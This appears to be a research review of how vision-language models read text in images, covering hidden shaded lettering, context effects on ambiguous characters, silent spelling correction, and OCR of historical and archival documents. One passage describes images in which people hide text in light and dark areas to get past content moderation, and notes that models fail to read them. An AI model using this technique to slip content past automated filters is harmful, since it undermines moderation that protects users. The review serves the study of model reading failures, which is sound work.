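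For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with two phrases of the same length in the same place, such as "SORRY ROBOT" over "HAPPY HUMAN". Sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading spells the other. Ten people and six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, read them at two sizes. The table shows how often they got the whole phrase right.

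| | Outlined text, 512×512 | Shaded text, 512×512 | Outlined text, 64×64 | Shaded text, 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.0% | 0% | 93.7% to 100% |

Once shrinking the image had erased the outlines, the models read the shaded letters almost perfectly. They could therefore recognize those letter shapes, and they seem to have failed at the larger size because the sharp outlines masked the shading.

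The comparison slightly favours people, who could squint or move back from the screen. They also saw both sizes, so some may have spotted the shaded phrase in a small image before they saw the large one.

Much the same happens with images that people use to get past content moderation. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos with text worked into the broad light and dark areas. Six people scored 98.6 out of 100 on edit-distance similarity, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The gap therefore remains in models much newer than those of 2025.

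To find the cause, Peng and colleagues blurred the images given to the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Its score rose from 26.4 to 39.3 with the number of visual tokens unchanged. With only 64 tokens, stronger blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine detail was evidently a large part of the problem, though the number of tokens may have mattered too.

Shrinking an image doesn't reliably help models read hidden content. *SemVink* (2025) reported that models read 91% to 100% of it when images were reduced to 32 to 128 pixels across. But when Peng and colleagues tested four leading models on reduced images from the same benchmark, none got more than about 34% right. The two studies used different models and procedures, which may explain the difference.

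Prompt wording is another possible cause. The detailed English prompt in *Visible Yet Unreadable* wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused", when one lay on top of the other. In the Chinese test, the contextual prompt lowered average similarity for several models, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 15.5% to 1.8%. Models told to expect an idiom may have named the wrong one or declined to answer.

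Better instructions don't help much with shaded letters. İncidelen and colleagues gave the models an accurate description of both layers and step-by-step instructions to ignore the outlines. Most models then returned a second phrase more often (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 1.09 phrases per image to 1.99), but the exact score for the shaded text never passed 1%. In some answers, the models got a few of the shaded letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often, the second phrase had nothing to do with the image.

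The stimuli may also be unfamiliar. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) hid two-character strings in patterns of coloured dots like those in tests for colour blindness. Sixteen people read 99.4% of the numbers and 93.3% of the strings that could also contain letters. GPT-4.1, the best of nine models, read 33.6% and 3.0%, although it read every number when the same digits appeared in plain black and white. The models' scores are now out of date, but the study's result for ResNet-50 is still useful. This standard image-recognition network, which has no language model, learned the task from 2,000 examples and scored 96.5% and 94.5%.

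Peng and colleagues likewise raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 88.6 by training it on hidden text, without changing its design. Training only the language model raised the score to 29.3, while training only the vision encoder raised it to 71.1. So for hidden text, much of the problem is in how the encoder represents the letters, and training can fix it.

None of these studies trained a model on cut Chinese characters, so a lack of structural knowledge could still contribute to the failures on them. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (2024) tested that knowledge by asking models how the parts of a character are arranged. Most had F1 scores below 50%. This supports the claim that models, at least those from 2024, have weak structural knowledge, but it doesn't show that this weakness caused the failures on cut idioms.

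Word familiarity may have affected the English test too. The models did best on words such as "keyboard", "alphabet" and "snapshot", and never read "cortices", "dendrite" or "synapses". Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to how much the letters overlap, but the easier words are also mostly more common, as one would expect if the language prior helped. One exception is "hardware", a common word that no model read.

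### Finding the point where one letter becomes another

None of these tests measures how strongly context influences which character a reader sees. To measure that, an experimenter has to take a shape that could be either of two characters and place it in different words.

The Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n") are well suited to this because they differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. In *Shape vs. Context*, Haraguchi (2026) trained a neural network on 364 fonts to turn each character image into 32 numbers and back. Blending the numbers for ソ with those for ン produced a series of 15 shapes, from a clear ソ at 0 to a clear ン at 1.

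Thirty people saw each shape on its own, in ten fonts, and chose between the two characters. The share of ン answers rose smoothly along the series and crossed 50% at about 0.43, the seventh shape. This is the people's switching point, where they favoured neither character.

A simple formula, which follows from the weighing rule in the first section, shows what context should do:

log odds of ン = k × (shape − switching point) + c

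Here k is how sharply the reader distinguishes the shapes, and c is how strongly context favours ン. Context moves the switching point by c ÷ k. Suppose k is 20 and a word makes ン ten times as likely as ソ, so c is about 2.3. The switching point then moves from 0.43 to about 0.31, and the reader accepts shapes closer to ソ as ン.

Tracing that movement would require putting the whole series of shapes into each word. Haraguchi instead put only the seventh shape into words. This shape is neutral for people, so their answers measure c directly. If 90% of them read it as ン in a word, the context gives odds of 9 to 1 for ン.

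About 390 people took part in this stage, and roughly 30 judged each word. Two models answered each question ten times. Both the people and the models chose a reading of the whole word from a list. If the ambiguous shape was the last letter of ワイン ("wine"), for example, choosing "wine" counted as reading it as ン, and choosing the nonword "wiso" counted as reading it as ソ. Some words, such as パソコン ("personal computer"), also contained a clear ソ or ン elsewhere.

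| Where the shape appears | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | ン about half the time | Never ン | ン about 40% of the time |
| In a word that needs ソ | Mostly ソ | Slightly more towards ン | Mostly ソ |
| In a word that needs ン | Mostly ン | Mostly ン | Almost always ン |
| In a word that needs ソ, with a clear ソ or ン nearby | Tended towards ソ | Similar to people | Similar to people |
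| In a word that needs ン, with a clear ソ or ン nearby | Mostly ン | About as much ン as people | Almost always ン |

Context influenced how both the models and the people read the shape, as one would expect from the word superiority effect. When the word needed ン, context influenced Gemini more than it influenced people. Relying heavily on context isn't a fault here, because the shape is ambiguous.

GPT-5.1 fits the formula less well. It never chose ン for the isolated shape in ten attempts, although the true rate could be as high as about a quarter. In words that need ソ, context should have kept its answers at ソ, but they shifted towards ン, so something other than the word's meaning must have changed its reading. The neighbouring characters may have made the stroke angles easier to compare, or the change from naming a character to choosing a word may have mattered. Since the list of answers included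 the real word, a model could also favour that word without using much detail from the image. Haraguchi suggests testing invented words next, which would help separate these effects.

The two models also differed from people on unambiguous shapes shown in isolation. At the ン end of the series, people chose ン nearly every time. Gemini did so less often, and GPT-5.1's answers shifted back towards ソ. A model can therefore misread a clear character shown alone but read it correctly in a word.

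Blur lowers k, so the same context should influence a reader more. Cheng and colleagues found this with SceneFaith's misspelled signs. After a moderate blur of the text, all 15 models gave the usual spelling more often. The rate rose from 19.5% to 40.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 9.0% to 18.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Correcting an error without finding it

To report a misspelling, a model needs to compare the spelling on the page with the word the writer intended. If it has already changed "dolphiin" to "dolphin" while transcribing, it no longer has the misspelling to compare.

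Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, tested error-finding on ReViCo, a benchmark of real photographs. One photograph shows a bakery sign with "tongues" instead of "tongs". Another shows a sticker for jars of black vinegar with 处 (chù, "place") instead of 醋 (cù, "vinegar"). In a comparison on 100 images, half of them with errors, people fully corrected 41 of the 50 faulty images and GPT-4o corrected 16. The human score comes from only two people, one for each language.

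Newer models have closed much of this gap. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 200 images, again with two people. They corrected 82 of the 100 faulty images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 57. The results on the full set of 1,229 images were as follows.

| Model | Faulty images flagged | Faulty images fully corrected | Flagged images that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
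| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 26.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 27.2% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 64.2% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Seed-2.0 (ByteDance) | 95.3% | 71.2% | 85.9% |

GPT-4o almost never raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the faulty images. GPT-5.4 flagged many more of them but fully corrected barely more than GPT-4o did, so noticing an error is a separate skill from working out the correction.

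Silent correction can't explain all the missed errors. If it did, models should do worse when asked to transcribe the text before checking it, because they would be checking their own corrected copy. When Liang and Zhang tried this, the F1 score for correcting individual words and characters rose from 33.1 to 45.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 36.5 to 44.0 for the 32B version. These models must have copied many of the errors faithfully, and seem to have missed them earlier because the prompt asked for the answer straight away. The small 3B version's score fell from 6.0 to 1.2, possibly because its transcripts had lost or garbled the errors.

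A related test replaced the photograph with a transcript that people had checked and that kept the misspelling. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 19.0 to 23.6, so having to read the text from the image had lowered its score. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B dropped from 35.1 to 31.7. Zhang, Liang and colleagues had deliberately chosen errors that require the picture, such as the jars that show 处 should be "vinegar", and the larger model evidently made some use of it.

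The problem is harder in handwritten Chinese. A pupil who leaves out a stroke may write a shape that isn't a character, and ordinary text has no code for it. The transcript must then show a valid character instead, unless the model can mark the error. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, asked models to find such malformed characters, and most did extremely poorly. The most common failure was to replace the malformed shape with the nearest real character. *DTRNet* (2026), which presents a recogniser for handwritten Chinese, describes a trade-off in which turning odd shapes into normal characters improves the transcript but makes the malformed ones harder to detect.

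Li and colleagues attribute the replacements to a language prior that dominates before the model has a reliable representation of the character. The answers alone can't rule out that the models overlooked the missing stroke.

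## Errors on street signs and historical documents

Researchers planted most of the errors in the tests described so far. Street signs, licence plates and old books naturally contain odd text, such as house numbers, half-hidden words and spellings that were normal in 1750. Models' mistakes on this material are closer to the ones users see, but their causes are harder to establish because nobody controlled the text.

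### Signs, plates and labels

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Liu and colleagues first edited signs, changing "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". Models such as Qwen2-VL still answered with the original words. They then built TextHalu-Bench from existing collections of photographs, including licence plates, driving videos and industrial scenes. It has 1,730 samples, chosen because they contain isolated numbers, incomplete words or rare strings. In one task, the model lists all the words in the picture. In the other, it answers a multiple-choice question whose wrong options include look-alike strings and more sensible words. The final score is the average F1 of the two tasks.

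On a text-reading test in a 2025 paper, people scored 96.8 and GPT-4o scored 45.3. Other scores in the paper suggest that this gap isn't a measure of guessing from context. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (48.3) and Mini-Monkey (46.5), did slightly better than GPT-4o. They also beat it on TextVQA, a benchmark that consists mostly of ordinary words, so their lead isn't specific to meaningless strings. The researchers also deliberately included faint, partly covered and unusual lettering, and a word that a model overlooks lowers the score just as one it wrongly corrects does.

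*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for listing the words and answering questions. Before any extra training, the team's older open model scored 19.4 on listing the words, where omissions count against it, and 33.2 on the questions.

SceneFaith is better evidence about the models of 2026 because it counts restored spellings separately from other errors. Besides greying out the scene around a sign, Cheng and colleagues placed pixel-identical text in two scenes. One scene matched the usual spelling, while the other suited an identifier, where an odd string is normal. Across 150 pairs, the 11 models rewrote the text an average of 11.2% of the time in the matching scene and 6.9% in the other. Nine of them rewrote it more often in the matching scene.

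Cropping the picture to the sign, and enlarging it where necessary, helped some models more than greying out the scene. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking rewrote 44.4% of signs in the full picture, 24.3% with the surroundings greyed out and 7.6% in the crop. The scene therefore explains only part of its rewriting. Much of the rest disappeared when the letters were larger, as the weighing rule predicts for stronger image evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with the crop than with the scene greyed out.

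On the 31 signs that swapped a lowercase "l" and "i", as in "ieopard" for "leopard", models returned the usual word 59.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the 120 signs with other look-alike swaps. A model that reads "ieopard" as "leopard" may have preferred the real word or mistaken the "i" for an "l".

### Greek and Arabic books

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional programs on scanned book pages, 90 in Ancient Greek and 140 in Arabic. The Greek pages, from 30 editions printed between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, have crowded layouts and small accents on many letters. The Arabic pages come from 15 books of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and each system received them one line at a time.

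The two traditional programs were Tesseract, trained mainly on synthetic or modern print, and Kraken, in versions trained on editions similar to those in the test. In the table, "real words" means the share of misread words that the system replaced with another word that exists in the language, ignoring errors in accents alone.

| System | Median CER, Greek | Median CER, Arabic | Real words, Greek | Real words, Arabic |
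|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | 21.2% | 34.3% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 16.3% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 32.2% | 49.9% |

The traditional programs ranked both above and below the VLMs in overall accuracy. Kraken was best in Arabic and tied for first in Greek, while Tesseract was last in Arabic and second to last in Greek. Training on similar books evidently mattered more than the type of system.

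The kinds of error differ more clearly. Only the VLMs repeated text endlessly, added formatting code or switched to Latin letters partway through an Arabic line. These failures were rare, with repetition affecting at most 1.5% of Arabic lines and Latin letters at most 2.7%, but they could be extreme. LightOnOCR repeated itself on 49 Arabic lines, where its average CER was 6,894%, or about 69 character errors for every character in the correct text.

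Conventional OCR engines also switch scripts. In Greek, mix-ups between Greek letters and Latin look-alikes made up 0.7% of Kraken's errors and 1.1% of Tesseract's, a larger share than for four of the five VLMs.

The VLMs also spread their errors over more lines than Kraken did. In Greek, LightOnOCR and Kraken had the same median CER, but Kraken got 53.4% of lines exactly right and LightOnOCR got 27.3%. An editor would therefore have to correct far more lines in LightOnOCR's transcript. Many of these corrections would be small, because accents and similar marks accounted for 37% to 57% of the VLMs' errors in Greek, compared with 16% to 17% for the traditional programs.

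### How many real words appear by accident?

Taken together, the VLMs turned 27.2% of the Greek words they misread and 44.5% of the Arabic words they misread into other real words. Both figures are higher than those of either traditional program. The difference in Arabic remained when Karamolegkou and colleagues looked only at the 946 words that every system misread, so it exists not only because the systems failed on different words.

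But the traditional programs also produced many real words. When a language has many short, similar words, misreading one letter often produces another word by accident. The share of the traditional programs' misreadings that were real words is a rough estimate of how often this happens. If the VLMs' misreadings had been real words only as often as Tesseract's were, the VLMs would still have produced almost 80% of their real-word errors in each language. At Kraken's rate, they would have produced 63% of them in Greek and 49% in Arabic.

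By this estimate, between a fifth and a half of the VLMs' real-word errors are not accidental, and a stronger language prior is the obvious candidate explanation. The estimate is crude, because traditional programs also have a weak prior and misread different letters. LightOnOCR also fell below both traditional programs in Greek, so not every VLM shows the excess.

### Shuffled words and shuffled letters

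Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested the same systems on pages they had rendered themselves, so they knew exactly what was printed. In one test, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In the other, they shuffled all the letters across each sentence but kept the word lengths the same. The table gives the median increase in CER, in percentage points. The Greek figures ignore accents and spaces.

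| Change to the text | VLMs, Greek | Traditional, Greek | VLMs, Arabic | Traditional, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 0.17 to 0.62 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.00 to 1.65 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Random letter order | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Changing the word order barely mattered, while changing the letters hurt every VLM more than it hurt either traditional program in both languages. Only Qwen3-VL-2B lost 42.5 points in Greek, and the other four VLMs lost between 12.6 and 17.1. On these pages, the useful context therefore came from letter patterns within words, and very little came from the surrounding sentence. Similarly, shuffling the words made no difference to DeepSeek-OCR on English pages at low compression.

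Sentence context may matter more on a faded page, as it did for DeepSeek-OCR at high compression. The rendered Greek and Arabic pages don't reproduce the full range of noise in real scans, so they can't show how much context helps with those scans. Ancient Greek also has fairly free word order, so a shuffled sentence may look less strange in Greek than in English.

Karamolegkou and colleagues say the large effect of shuffled letters is consistent with models repairing the text, but could also mean that VLMs are more sensitive to unfamiliar letter sequences. Models can hardly repair the text in this version of the test, because shuffling letters across a whole sentence leaves strings that no longer resemble particular original words.

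The team also ran milder versions that swapped or scrambled letters in 5%, 10% or 25% of the words, so that there were original words a model could restore. In these tests too, the VLMs' errors rose faster than those of the traditional programs as the share of altered words increased.

Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so shuffling them alters their appearance as well as their order. The researchers measured these shape changes and found that they didn't consistently predict the loss in accuracy.

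### Old spellings in English print

Eighteenth-century English books contain many spellings that now look like mistakes, such as "Antient". They also use the long s (ſ), which looks so much like an f that "same" and "fame" can be hard to tell apart. Knowing the language helps a reader choose between those two words, but it can also lead the reader to change "Antient" to "Ancient".

In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B with TrOCR, a smaller model built only for OCR. They trained both on about 195,000 single-line images, with transcripts that kept the original spelling, and tested them on about 10,000 lines from other books.

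| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|
| CER, all lines | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| WER, all lines | 2.48% | 3.89% |
| CER, colour scans | 0.50% | 0.82% |
| CER, black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% |

The VLM made fewer errors in every comparison. But it changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts", even after training on transcripts that kept such spellings. Some of its other errors changed the meaning, such as reading "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" as "Gentleman of the Britains".

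Vesalainen and colleagues attribute these changes to the VLM's stronger language prior. Their examples support this, but their overall counts do not show a clear difference between the two models. Both often produced real words when they made errors, and apart from changes to the long s, they normalised spelling at similar rates. However, TrOCR mostly split joined letters, as in "Caesar" for "Cæsar", while the VLM also modernised whole words.

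TrOCR could also produce misleading words, as when it changed "his inequality to fulfil" to "his incapable to fulfil". Its text decoder writes each line piece by piece, so TrOCR is not a pure letter reader, and the comparison is between two models with different priors. TrOCR may have been at a further disadvantage on long lines because it squeezes every image into a fixed shape.

Giving the VLM single lines may have caused some of its errors. It read "tarded not the execution" as "seemed not the execution", and "ward to assert" as "used to assert". Both lines probably begin with the second half of a word split at a line break, such as "retarded" or "forward". The previous line would have shown that "tarded" was the end of a word. Without that line, the fragment makes no sense, and the VLM replaced it with a word that fits the rest of the line.

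### Names and misspellings in a Uruguayan archive

Changed words can have serious consequences in records of state violence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Most are typewritten reports, and the images are very noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm. Systems that accepted free-form instructions were told to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages.

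The table shows the CER for some of the systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

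On a typical page, the best VLMs made far fewer errors than the traditional programs. But docTR had a lower mean CER than Qwen 3.6 with reasoning and several of the OCR-specialised VLMs, so the paper's conclusion that VLMs consistently did better doesn't hold for the mean. The VLMs' means were much higher than their medians because the models failed badly on a few pages, where they skipped large areas of text or repeated themselves, often after a long row of dots.

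The VLMs have a clearer lead in mean WER, which is 15.1% for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning and 31.4% for docTR. A program that makes one small mistake in many words has a moderate CER but a high WER.

The researchers also compared the transcripts with the pages by hand. The VLMs corrected misspellings inconsistently, as with "avejas" and "permamentes". docTR did not appear to correct spelling, but it sometimes garbled the words. Surya-OCR corrected fewer Spanish misspellings than the other VLMs, but it often produced an English word when the print was unclear, which suggests that it had a strong prior for the wrong language.

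Some models also added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. Others replaced one person or country with another, usually in legible text. When a patch had no readable text, most of the VLMs wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable, as instructed. Different models wrote different words, so the words most likely came from their priors.

The paper shows by example that current open models can invent a name in a historical record. It doesn't measure how often these errors occur.

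### Context or a misread letter?

*When Low CER is Not Enough* separates visual mistakes, such as reading a blurred "e" as "c", from hallucinations, which it defines as plausible text that the image doesn't support. The distinction is hard to apply when a single letter changes one real word into another. Suppose a Spanish page has "casa" (house) and the transcript has "cosa" (thing). The model may have misread the "a" as an "o", or it may have predicted "cosa" from the rest of the sentence. Both causes produce the same transcript, and they can also act together when the "a" is unclear and the model uses context to choose the letter.

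Some errors are easier to explain than others. An extra name in a list can't come from misread letters if nothing on the page corresponds to it. "Merely" and "rigorously" look so different that confusion between letter shapes is unlikely. The cause of the change from "imploy" to "employ" is less certain because only one letter differs, but a model that often modernises spellings and rarely makes the opposite change is probably biased towards modern spellings.

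Researchers can also attribute errors to the influence of language when that cause is doubtful. *LinguDistill* attributes several handwriting errors to its model's stronger language prior, including "beer" read as "6er" and "soul" read as "saul". But a preference for real words should have favoured "beer" and "soul", so these errors look more like confused letter shapes. The same model also changed "PEAEC" to "peace", which fits the explanation well.

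A transcript alone therefore can't settle most one-letter cases. Karamolegkou and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with and without the image, and the results differed between models and languages.

### Why a low error rate can hide a serious mistake

Character error rate (CER) gives every character the same weight. Suppose two systems transcribe a 2,000-character page from an archive. The first makes 20 one-letter mistakes that produce non-words, such as "dcl" for the Spanish "del", so its CER is 1%. The second makes one mistake, changing the surname "Pereira" to "Ferreira", which counts as two edits and gives a CER of 0.1%.

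The second transcript is ten times better by this measure, but it has the wrong person's name, Ferreira instead of Pereira, and nothing in the text reveals the mistake. The page will therefore be missing from archive searches for Pereira and will wrongly appear in searches for Ferreira. The mistakes in the first transcript are easier to catch, since a reader can correct most of them without looking at the page and a spelling checker will flag nearly all of them.

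A few wrong characters can also change the meaning of a text substantially. Replacing "rigorously" with "merely" takes seven edits, or 0.35% of the characters on the same page, and nearly reverses the sentence's account of how strictly a law was enforced. *When Low CER is Not Enough* therefore recommends marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference text and scoring them separately.

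### When VLMs still save work

A lower total error rate still helps, since every error may need correcting. Vesalainen and colleagues conclude that the VLM's lower error rate may outweigh its tendency to modernise, even for demanding editorial work, provided that editors watch for this tendency. Modern spellings may even improve a search index of old newspapers, because most people will type "ancient" rather than "antient".

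In *Quid est VERITAS?*, Bassanini, Biancardi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much time a VLM could save. They transcribed a 1978 edition of a Renaissance history of Milan, whose modern type is much easier to read than the print in the other studies. On 100 sample pages, the OCR-specialised VLM dots.ocr had a WER of 1.1%, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This was 67.6% lower than that of ABBYY FineReader, a commercial OCR program whose WER was therefore about 3.4%.

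Experts took an average of 2 minutes and 15 seconds to correct a page from ABBYY, or about 63 hours for the 1,688-page edition. Bassanini and colleagues estimated about 20 hours for the VLM by assuming that correction time would fall in proportion to the number of wrong words. They didn't time anyone correcting the VLM's transcript. Real-word errors could make the saving smaller, because an editor has to compare the text with the page to find them, which takes time even when a page has no errors.

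VLMs have less of an advantage on difficult handwriting. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested systems on eight collections of Arabic text without training them on any. On single lines from one set of historical manuscripts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Tesseract both had a character error rate of about 70%, too high for either transcript to be of much use. VLMs did better than Tesseract on whole manuscript pages, possibly because a page provides more context. But on a set of student essays, the VLM got stuck repeating text on about 28% of pages when it always chose the most probable next token.

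Farazi and colleagues recommend trying several methods on a small, hand-transcribed sample before processing a collection. A library that already has enough transcribed pages to train its own recogniser should test that option too, because Kraken's character error rate on the printed Arabic books was 3.1%, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model.

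## What measurements inside the models show

When a transcript is ambiguous, researchers can sometimes tell from the probabilities and vectors behind it whether the model misread a letter or substituted a likelier word. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of this work uses open models.

### How much the image adds to a word's probability

Image gain measures how much more probable a token becomes when the model has the image:

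image gain = log p(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log p(token | prompt, text so far).

Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the gain by feeding each model its own transcript token by token, once with the page image and once without. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0 means the image did not change the token's probability, 0.7 means the image doubled it, and 2.3 means the image multiplied it by ten.

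Here are two invented errors:

| Printed | Model writes | Probability without image | Probability with image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have a serious prbolem | problem | 40% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Signed by J. Pereira | Ferreira | 0.05% | 50% | 6.9 |

In the first case, the sentence alone made "problem" likely, and the image added little. In the second, nothing in the sentence made "Ferreira" likely, so something in the image must have led the model to it, most likely a letter it misread.

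Gain can be low even when the model reads a word perfectly. A word that already has a 40% probability can gain at most 0.9. In Greek, the median gain for correctly transcribed tokens was 0.45 to 1.12, because many of them were easy to predict. For this reason, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared kinds of error with each other rather than with correct text.

A better measure would also include the gain of the printed word. Suppose the image raises the probability of "prbolem" from one in a million to 40%, a gain of 12.9. The image then favours the printed form over "problem" by about 320,000 to 1, and the model writes "problem" only because its prior favours that word by 400,000 to 1. If the image had only doubled the probability of "prbolem", it would have given the model little evidence of the misspelling. If the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule, the difference between the two gains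 is the logarithm of the evidence from the image, which is the first bracket in the weighing rule. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured only the tokens that the models wrote, so their figures can't distinguish these two situations.

The study compared two kinds of error on the scanned pages. In errors it calls perceptual, the model wrote the right letter with the wrong accent or in a variant form. In the other kind, the model wrote a different word in the same script. The table gives median gains, and the Greek difference is between the two kinds of error within each page.

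| Model | Accent or variant, Greek | Different word, Greek | Difference within page, Greek | Accent or variant, Arabic | Different word, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | +0.10 (not significant) | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | +0.68 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

When olmOCR wrote a wrong Greek word, that word was typically almost as likely without the image as with it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image typically made the wrong word about seven times as likely. Yet 32.2% of each model's misread Greek words were other real words, so errors that look alike in a transcript can have different causes. olmOCR seems to have filled in words it expected, which fits its high share of restored spellings on FaithC4, while Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have been misled by something on the page.

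The error categories make this interpretation less certain. A wrong accent is a much smaller mistake than a misread letter, and a misread letter that turns one word into another appears to count as a different word. Some of Qwen3-VL-8B's high-gain errors may be misread letters of this kind. In Arabic, different-word errors had lower gain than accent and variant errors in all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues report no page-by-page comparison for Arabic.

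The gain for Latin letters depended heavily on the script. When a model wrote a Latin look-alike for a Greek letter, the median gain was 4.1 to 5.7, so the shapes on the page probably triggered the mistake. In Arabic, which has few Latin look-alikes, the gain for Latin letters was only 0.2 to 1.4.

### Following one scrambled word through the layers

Image gain compares only the final probabilities. Lee and colleagues examined the steps that lead to them in Qwen3-VL-4B, whose language model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. In each layer, attention lets one position in the sequence take in information from others, including visual tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately.

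The measurements come from the team's single-word test, in which the model reads one highlighted word on a page. For each of 500 English pages, the team compared the altered versions of the word with the unaltered one in two ways:

- Similarity compares the feed-forward output at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A score of 1 means that the altered word made no difference to the direction of the vector.
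- The attention ratio compares how much attention the highlighted area gets when the model writes its first token. A ratio of 2 means twice as much as for the unaltered word.

| Layer | Similarity, scrambled | Similarity, random | Attention ratio, scrambled | Attention ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
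| 28 | 0.942 | 0.898 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 35 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 1.39 | 1.13 |

Up to layer 12, altering the word barely changes the vector at the end of the prompt, probably because that position has not yet taken in much from the image. The change then grows in later layers and is largest with random letters.

In most of these layers, scrambled words get more attention than unaltered ones, but the model still restored the usual spelling of 4.9% of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the change but fails to act on it. The figures don't fully support this, because the attention ratios are averages over all scrambled words, 69% of which the model copied exactly. They would support the conclusion only if they were high for the restored words in particular.

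#### Similar vectors and restored words

Lee and colleagues then sorted the 409 scrambled words in the analysis by their similarity at layer 35 and divided them into quarters. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the most similar quarter and one was in the next. The paper reports a rewriting rate of 4.66% for the most similar quarter, but that figure is 19 divided by all 409 words. The quarter has about 102 words, so the model restored about 19% of them.

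The corrected figure makes the link between similarity and rewriting look stronger, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that similarity determines whether the model rewrites. Layer 35 is the last layer, and its output feeds almost directly into the choice of the first token. If the model is about to write "problem" for both the normal and the scrambled word, the two vectors will be alike. The similarity may therefore only reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. The same link at layer 20 or 24 would be more informative, and changing the vector there to see whether the answer changes would test whether similarity causes the rewriting.

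#### Is there a cutoff at eight letters?

The paper also reports a sharp cutoff, with no rewriting of words of eight letters or more. The counts behind it are small:

| Letters in the word | Scrambled words | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 5 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 |
| 6 | 70 | 7 |
| 7 | 63 | 2 |
| 8 or more | 138 | 0 |

Short scrambled words were clearly restored more often: 18 of 208 words with four to six letters, compared with 2 of 201 longer ones. Those two both had seven letters, and none of the 138 words with eight or more letters was restored. But if the true rate were the same for all words of seven letters or more, both restorations would still fall among the seven-letter words about one time in ten. Zero out of 138 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The results therefore support a decline with length, but not a sharp drop between seven and eight letters.

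#### Answers from elsewhere on the page

In 3.9% of the scrambled cases, the model gave an answer unrelated to the highlighted word, usually another prominent word from the same page. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage and attribute it to the same mechanism as rewriting. But the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of unaltered words. In many of these cases, it may have failed to find the highlighted word, which has little to do with spelling.

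### Do models read better when they attend to the text?

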